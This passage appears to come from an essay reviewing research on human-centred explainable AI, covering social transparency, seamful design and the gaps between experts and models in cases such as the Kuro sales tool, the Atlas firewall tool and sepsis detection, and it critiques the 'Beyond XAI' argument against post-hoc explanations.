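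| Explanations | What reasons the system can give, and in what form | Can it answer "why", "why not" and "what if"? | Data scientists, engineers who design explanations, end-users |
| Trust | How much people trust the system, and how much they should | What harms trust, what helps, and what else do people need? | Mainly end-users |
| Ability to act | What people need before they can act on an explanation | What would help someone accept or reject this advice for good reasons? | End-users |
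| Values | Where the organisation's aims clash with what its staff expect | Who takes the blame when the AI is wrong? | Managers, HR staff, developers, end-users |

The researchers had drawn up new questionnaires, but the staff objected to extra forms when the company already had documents covering some of the same topics. A team therefore answers the technical questions mostly from datasheets, model cards and the XAI Question Bank. Blank entries are useful too. The team could not complete the model card for Kuro because outside vendors had supplied part of it, and the blanks showed what the company didn't know about its own product.

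A team can start with any of the six parts. Its first look at a part gives it a *baseline understanding*. The team may return to that part after learning something elsewhere, and form an *updated understanding*. Either kind of understanding can lead to a *design recommendation*, which is a proposed change to the product or to the company's rules. The team stops when further visits turn up nothing new.

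### What colleagues did with the same advice

Sellers avoided Kuro mostly for social reasons. Less experienced sellers saw the expensive system as "godlike" and stayed away because they felt unable to disagree with it. Experienced sellers thought they knew better. The confidence score didn't help people act, and one seller asked, "Confidence with respect to what?" Junior sellers didn't know how far they could change a price, and many sellers thought the technical staff wanted to automate them out of their jobs.

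Kuro's designers had pictured one person consulting the system, but a team of about five sellers typically served each client. Many sellers worked around this by asking a colleague for advice in person. They wanted similar help from Kuro, so that they could see how other people had acted on its recommendations.

The researchers tried this out with a shared spreadsheet that sellers pinned in their chat channel. For any borderline recommendation, a seller entered its reference number, whether they had accepted or rejected it, and a tweet-length reason. Within a week, the sheet had over 400 entries, and sellers had started voting for useful comments unprompted. Use of Kuro rose from 10% to 42%. The company then built the record into the product, so that sellers could see beside each recommendation who else had done what, when and why, and use reached 87%.

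Those four items make up social transparency, which Ehsan and others proposed in 2021 and which complements an ordinary explanation. A list of factors can show a seller how Kuro arrived at a price of $1.2 million, and a colleague's note that a similar client had just cut its budget and got a 10% discount can show the seller what to do about it. A junior seller who reads a few such notes will also have some idea of which changes the company accepts.

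The record is what Ackerman called a *first-order approximation*, a workable change that solves part of a problem and has a known drawback. It helped sellers judge a price, but they had to spend time writing notes, and it did nothing about the audits or the fear of losing jobs. Ackerman's other partial remedy was the *palliative*, which leaves the system as it is and changes what people know, believe or are allowed to do. Teaching new sellers how far they could move a price would have been a palliative.

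### A firewall tool and a dismissal

Ehsan and colleagues then used the finished framework at a cybersecurity company. The company had spent $10 million on Atlas, an AI system that helped analysts find and close open ports in a firewall. A port is a numbered channel for network traffic, and attackers can get in through one that somebody forgot to close. Atlas was 92% accurate, but less than 2% of the workforce used it.

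The researchers shadowed ten analysts for two weeks and found them afraid to act on Atlas's explanations. All of them knew the story of Julie, a colleague the company had fired for closing ports on Atlas's mistaken advice. One analyst asked, "why should I trust something that has no skin in the game?"

The team then worked through the other parts of the framework. The model belonged to an outside vendor, so nobody at the company could inspect it. When managers learned this, they renegotiated the contract to take some of the liability off the analysts. The team had also believed that the company could update the data only every three years, until auditors explained that it could do so every year. This led to a design recommendation to show the date of the last update beside Atlas's advice.

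The analysts adapted social transparency to their own work. They wanted the record to include how each past decision had turned out, and they voted to show a colleague's years of experience instead of a name. The company also used palliatives, including an educational campaign led by the analysts and new training that covered the vendor's contract. Within a month of the changes, 93% of staff were using Atlas, and use averaged 94% over the next four months.

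The researchers evaluated the framework in a two-day workshop with 23 engineers, designers, managers and compliance staff. Participants said it had exposed blind spots and improved relations between departments. They also complained that nobody knew who was responsible for each part, and that some developers couldn't see at first why anyone else should discuss the model. None of the participants was listed as an analyst, so the praise came from people who build and govern such systems rather than those who have to act on the systems' advice.

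### What a rise in use can prove

These increases are large, and the second lasted for months, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain it. But neither company had a comparison group. At the cybersecurity company, the colleagues' notes came with a safer contract and new training, and an assurance that what happened to Julie wouldn't happen to anyone else might have been enough to cause the increase. The spreadsheet is better evidence, because Ehsan and colleagues mention no other change that week. But the workshops and interviews may have shown sellers that managers wanted them to use Kuro.

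Higher use also doesn't mean better decisions. If 8% of Atlas's recommendations are wrong, raising its use from 2% to 94% means people see far more bad advice, which they might follow. The researchers write that the record helped analysts trust Atlas appropriately, but they don't report whether sellers set better prices or how much good and bad advice analysts accepted before and after. A company could test this by giving the record to a random half of its teams and comparing how often each half rejects bad advice.

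Colleagues' notes could even make mistakes harder to catch. Suppose five analysts each judge Atlas's advice correctly 80% of the time. If they decide independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If four copy the first, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, yet a sixth analyst will see five people in agreement. Votes for useful comments could make this worse by drawing attention to mistakes that are stated confidently.

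Recording outcomes is a good safeguard because later readers can see which decisions went badly. But some outcomes never become known. For example, a seller who loses a client may not find out whether a lower price would have kept the client. As another safeguard, a product could hide the notes until users have made their own first judgement.

A manager could use a record of how staff respond to an AI system to pick out employees who overrule it too often, or to find someone to blame after an expensive mistake. Leaving out names gives little protection in a team of five if only one person has 15 years' experience. The record could also protect someone like Julie, who could use it to show that senior colleagues had followed similar advice. Staff would need to know who can read their notes, and for what purpose, before they could safely write honest ones.

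Social transparency also depends on having coworkers. Ehsan and colleagues expect social factors to matter less when one person uses a system alone. In their cases, the builders and users worked for the same organisation. The tenant using a chatbot has no record of what other tenants did with similar answers and no easy way to reach its builders.

### Showing where the system doesn't fit

Users may also need to know about changes in the world that the system has missed. *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) uses the word *seam* for any such mismatch between what a system's builders assumed and the conditions in which people use it. Designers usually try to hide seams so that a product feels effortless. *Seamful design* means showing the ones that would help users. An older example is a building map that marks where the Wi-Fi is weak, so that people can choose where to work.

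The researchers' main example is Nadia, a loan officer whose AI system has rejected Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. She can see nothing wrong in the list of factors behind the decision. But the bank last updated the system in 2020, when applicants could have no more than three active loans. The limit rose to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew this, she could ask for a manual review. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of the model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model applied the old rule correctly.

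To find seams before they cause trouble, a team goes through three steps:

1. It imagines a breakdown, such as loan officers accepting whatever the system recommends.
2. It asks what its own members could do to cause that breakdown, at each of six stages from collecting data to maintaining the product. It writes down each seam as a difference between what the designers expect and what may really happen.
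3. It decides which seams to show. Each one has to help users act on the system's advice, contest it, or adapt it to their own purposes.

Asking people how to cause a failure is a clever way to stop them from jumping to solutions. It also helps with failures that nobody has thought to ask about, since a team can imagine a fault without having seen it. But somebody at the bank presumably knew that the rule had changed, so the process may be most useful for getting such information to the person who needs it.

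In the study, 43 people tried the process on Nadia's case, in sessions averaging 65 minutes. They came up with 85 seams and chose to show 47, of which 35 came from the stages after release. Only one participant had known anything about seamful design beforehand, but all of them applied it to an example from their own field. One described an airline's pricing system built on pre-Covid data. Knowing this might have kept travel agents from either trusting its prices blindly or rejecting them all.

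Only five of the participants were loan officers, and most of the others built, studied or governed AI. The participants thought that showing seams would improve users' understanding and control, but nobody in the study made a lending decision with the seams visible. Ehsan and colleagues describe the findings as formative. A proper test would check whether officers who see the seams catch more cases like Ahmed's without overruling good decisions.

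Step 3 also involves a conflict of interest. Participants worried that a product team eager to sell would clash with the ethics team over what to show, and the most useful seams may well be the most embarrassing. A bank that knows its model applies an outdated rule should preferably fix the model, though the researchers point out that regulation can prevent a quick update. Until the model is updated, a warning is better than nothing, but it leaves Nadia to spot every affected applicant herself.

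### When the experts are wrong too

Nadia was right and her system was wrong, but users are sometimes mistaken too. In *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025) studied how three organisations dealt with this while developing AI tools. They compared what the data scientists believe, what the experts in the field believe, what the model has learned, and what is true. Any two of these can differ, so there are six possible gaps.

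One of the organisations was an Australian state's revenue office, which wanted to predict who would fall behind on land tax. Tax staff explained to the data scientists what events such as three late payments might mean, and a business architect translated between the two groups. The tax staff learned that a 90% risk was not a certainty, so the system shouldn't send letters without a person checking.

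The tax staff then learned from the tool that some people paid late because they had once been on an interest-free payment plan and believed they still were. They also learned that some debtors under 35 hadn't responded to repeated letters, apparently because the office had an old address for them. The office began emailing this age group, and more of them paid on time.

The second organisation was developing a tool for a hospital emergency department to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the clinical director, people had treated a pulse above 120 as a sign of sepsis and a pulse of 119 as harmless. The project showed that no single cut-off was reliable. The developers were also wrong to assume that nurses regularly walked round the waiting room to check on patients, as the official procedure required. The nurses were too busy, so the developers had to rethink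 how the tool would fit into the nurses' work.

The third case was a large US-based company whose tool checked contractors' safety documents. In a blind test, the manager who had written the criteria disagreed with the tool, went back to the document and found that the tool had been right. The finished tool highlights the few words behind each verdict, so a reviewer can quickly compare them with the full text. Fok and Weld recommend this kind of explanation because people can use it to verify the answer.

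These cases add something the six-part framework lacks. Ehsan and colleagues asked why experienced sellers distrusted Kuro, but not whether the sellers actually knew better. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, however, say little about who takes the blame for a mistake, which was the main worry of Atlas's analysts. A company would do well to investigate both questions.

The evidence comes from 15 interviews with 11 people, mostly builders and managers. None of them was a triage nurse or a call-centre worker, and the hospital had only completed pilot tests. The company with the contractor tool also retrains it on reviewers' corrections, which can improve the model but can also reproduce their mistakes. If reviewers trust the tool, their agreement with it is no longer independent evidence that it is right. All three organisations had a say in how their tool worked, but a company that buys a ready-made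 chatbot may not.

Research in clinical settings has focused on the technical side. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025), which also draws on Ackerman's account of the gap, reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in medical AI. More than 80% used methods such as SHAP that explain a model after training, and a typical study involved fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but they often took extra mental effort and didn't match the way clinicians reason. The review also cites earlier work that attributes the slow adoption of such tools partly to developers' neglect of clinicians' routines and teamwork.

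A mental-health case that Ehsan and colleagues used to develop their framework illustrates the last point. Clinicians tried a prototype that looked for signs of illness in Facebook posts that patients had agreed to share, and they wanted to know how their colleagues had used its findings. If a psychiatrist doesn't act on a worsening trend, a therapist needs to know whether the psychiatrist judged it a false alarm or never saw it. The researchers suggest that a later version show this information, which would need stricter privacy rules than a list of prices. Clinicians also worried that patients who knew about the tool would start censoring their posts.

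### Whether to give up on explaining AI

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think that no amount of work on the social side can rescue the field. Their target is narrower than the title suggests. It is the practice of explaining a complex model after training in order to earn users' trust or bring it to the right level. In outline, their argument has six premises:

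1. Explanations fail in practice. People follow an AI more whether it is right or wrong, and the main beneficiaries are developers.
2. No explanation of a complex model can be both accurate and understandable. A full account overwhelms people, and a simple one leaves things out or makes them up.
3. Using a simpler model to explain a complex one defeats itself. If the simple model matches the complex one completely, the complex model was never a black box and needed no explanation. If it doesn't match, someone needs a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on.
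4. Explanations describe the model, but people take them as facts about the world. If a chart lists age as a factor in a loan decision, it doesn't follow that age affects whether people repay.
5. The field depends on false assumptions, for example that people must understand how a system works before they can trust it.
6. Human-centred reform leaves these faults in place. If experts approve an unfaithful explanation, the result is "expert-endorsed misinformation", and charting the gap doesn't remove the paradoxes.

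They conclude that experts should test and certify AI systems so that other people can rely on the experts. Doctors have used paracetamol safely for decades without fully understanding its mechanism, because clinical trials established that it works.

The first premise has a lot of evidence behind it, including several of the experiments on feature attribution. There are exceptions, such as the highlighted paths through mazes, and the paper's evidence varies in strength. In one study it cites, of 457 clinicians, a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't prevent the harm, but the result doesn't show that they caused it, since biased advice could do the same without them. The fourth premise is right as a warning about how people read explanations. The fifth is right that people can trust what they don't understand, but someone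 refused a loan may want an explanation for reasons other than trust.

The second premise is too sweeping. If the bank replaced its simple scoring formula with an enormous neural network, it could still tell our applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of $50,000, and check this by running the network with that figure. The statement would then be accurate and easy to understand, although nobody could follow the network's inner workings. It would be incomplete, but it isn't meant to describe the whole model.

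The third premise fails because an imperfect explanation doesn't need another explanation. It needs testing. A bank could run the simple model and the complex one on thousands of applications and publish how often they disagree. Afroogh and colleagues accept this kind of testing as a basis for relying on a black-box model, so it is hard to see why it shouldn't also do for an explanation. (Such a test can show that the simple model predicts what the complex one will do, but not that both reach their answers in the same way.)

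The sixth premise applies the argument to workplaces, and it is probably the weakest. Afroogh and colleagues cite Kuro's 10% use as proof that technical performance is not enough, but they leave out the later rise to 87%. They accuse reformers of concentrating on technology and ignoring trust, the ability to act and values, but Ehsan and colleagues added all three. The remedy at the sales company was a set of notes by other sellers and involved no simplified copy of the model, so the supposed paradoxes don't apply to it. Afroogh and colleagues also say at the start that their paper doesn't cover the broader, human-centred view of explanation, so their argument can't show that this approach is hopeless. A better objection to the Kuro case is that it had no comparison group.

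Their alternative is valuable but can't fully replace explanations, because a system that passes every test of average accuracy may still refuse our applicant over an outdated debt figure. Afroogh and colleagues also acknowledge that certification could bring in the experts' own biases, cause delays, give powerful interests too much influence, and leave some people without access to a certified expert.

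The two sides are closer than the word "beyond" implies. Afroogh and colleagues would keep LIME and SHAP as tools for developers, and they want systems to suit their communication to different groups of users. For AI agents, they recommend audit trails that record what each agent did and when, much as the sellers' spreadsheet did for people, and that nobody can secretly alter. The strongest part of their case is a rule that companies could adopt now, which is not to offer users a simplified account of a model's reasoning as a reason to trust the model unless that account has been tested for accuracy.
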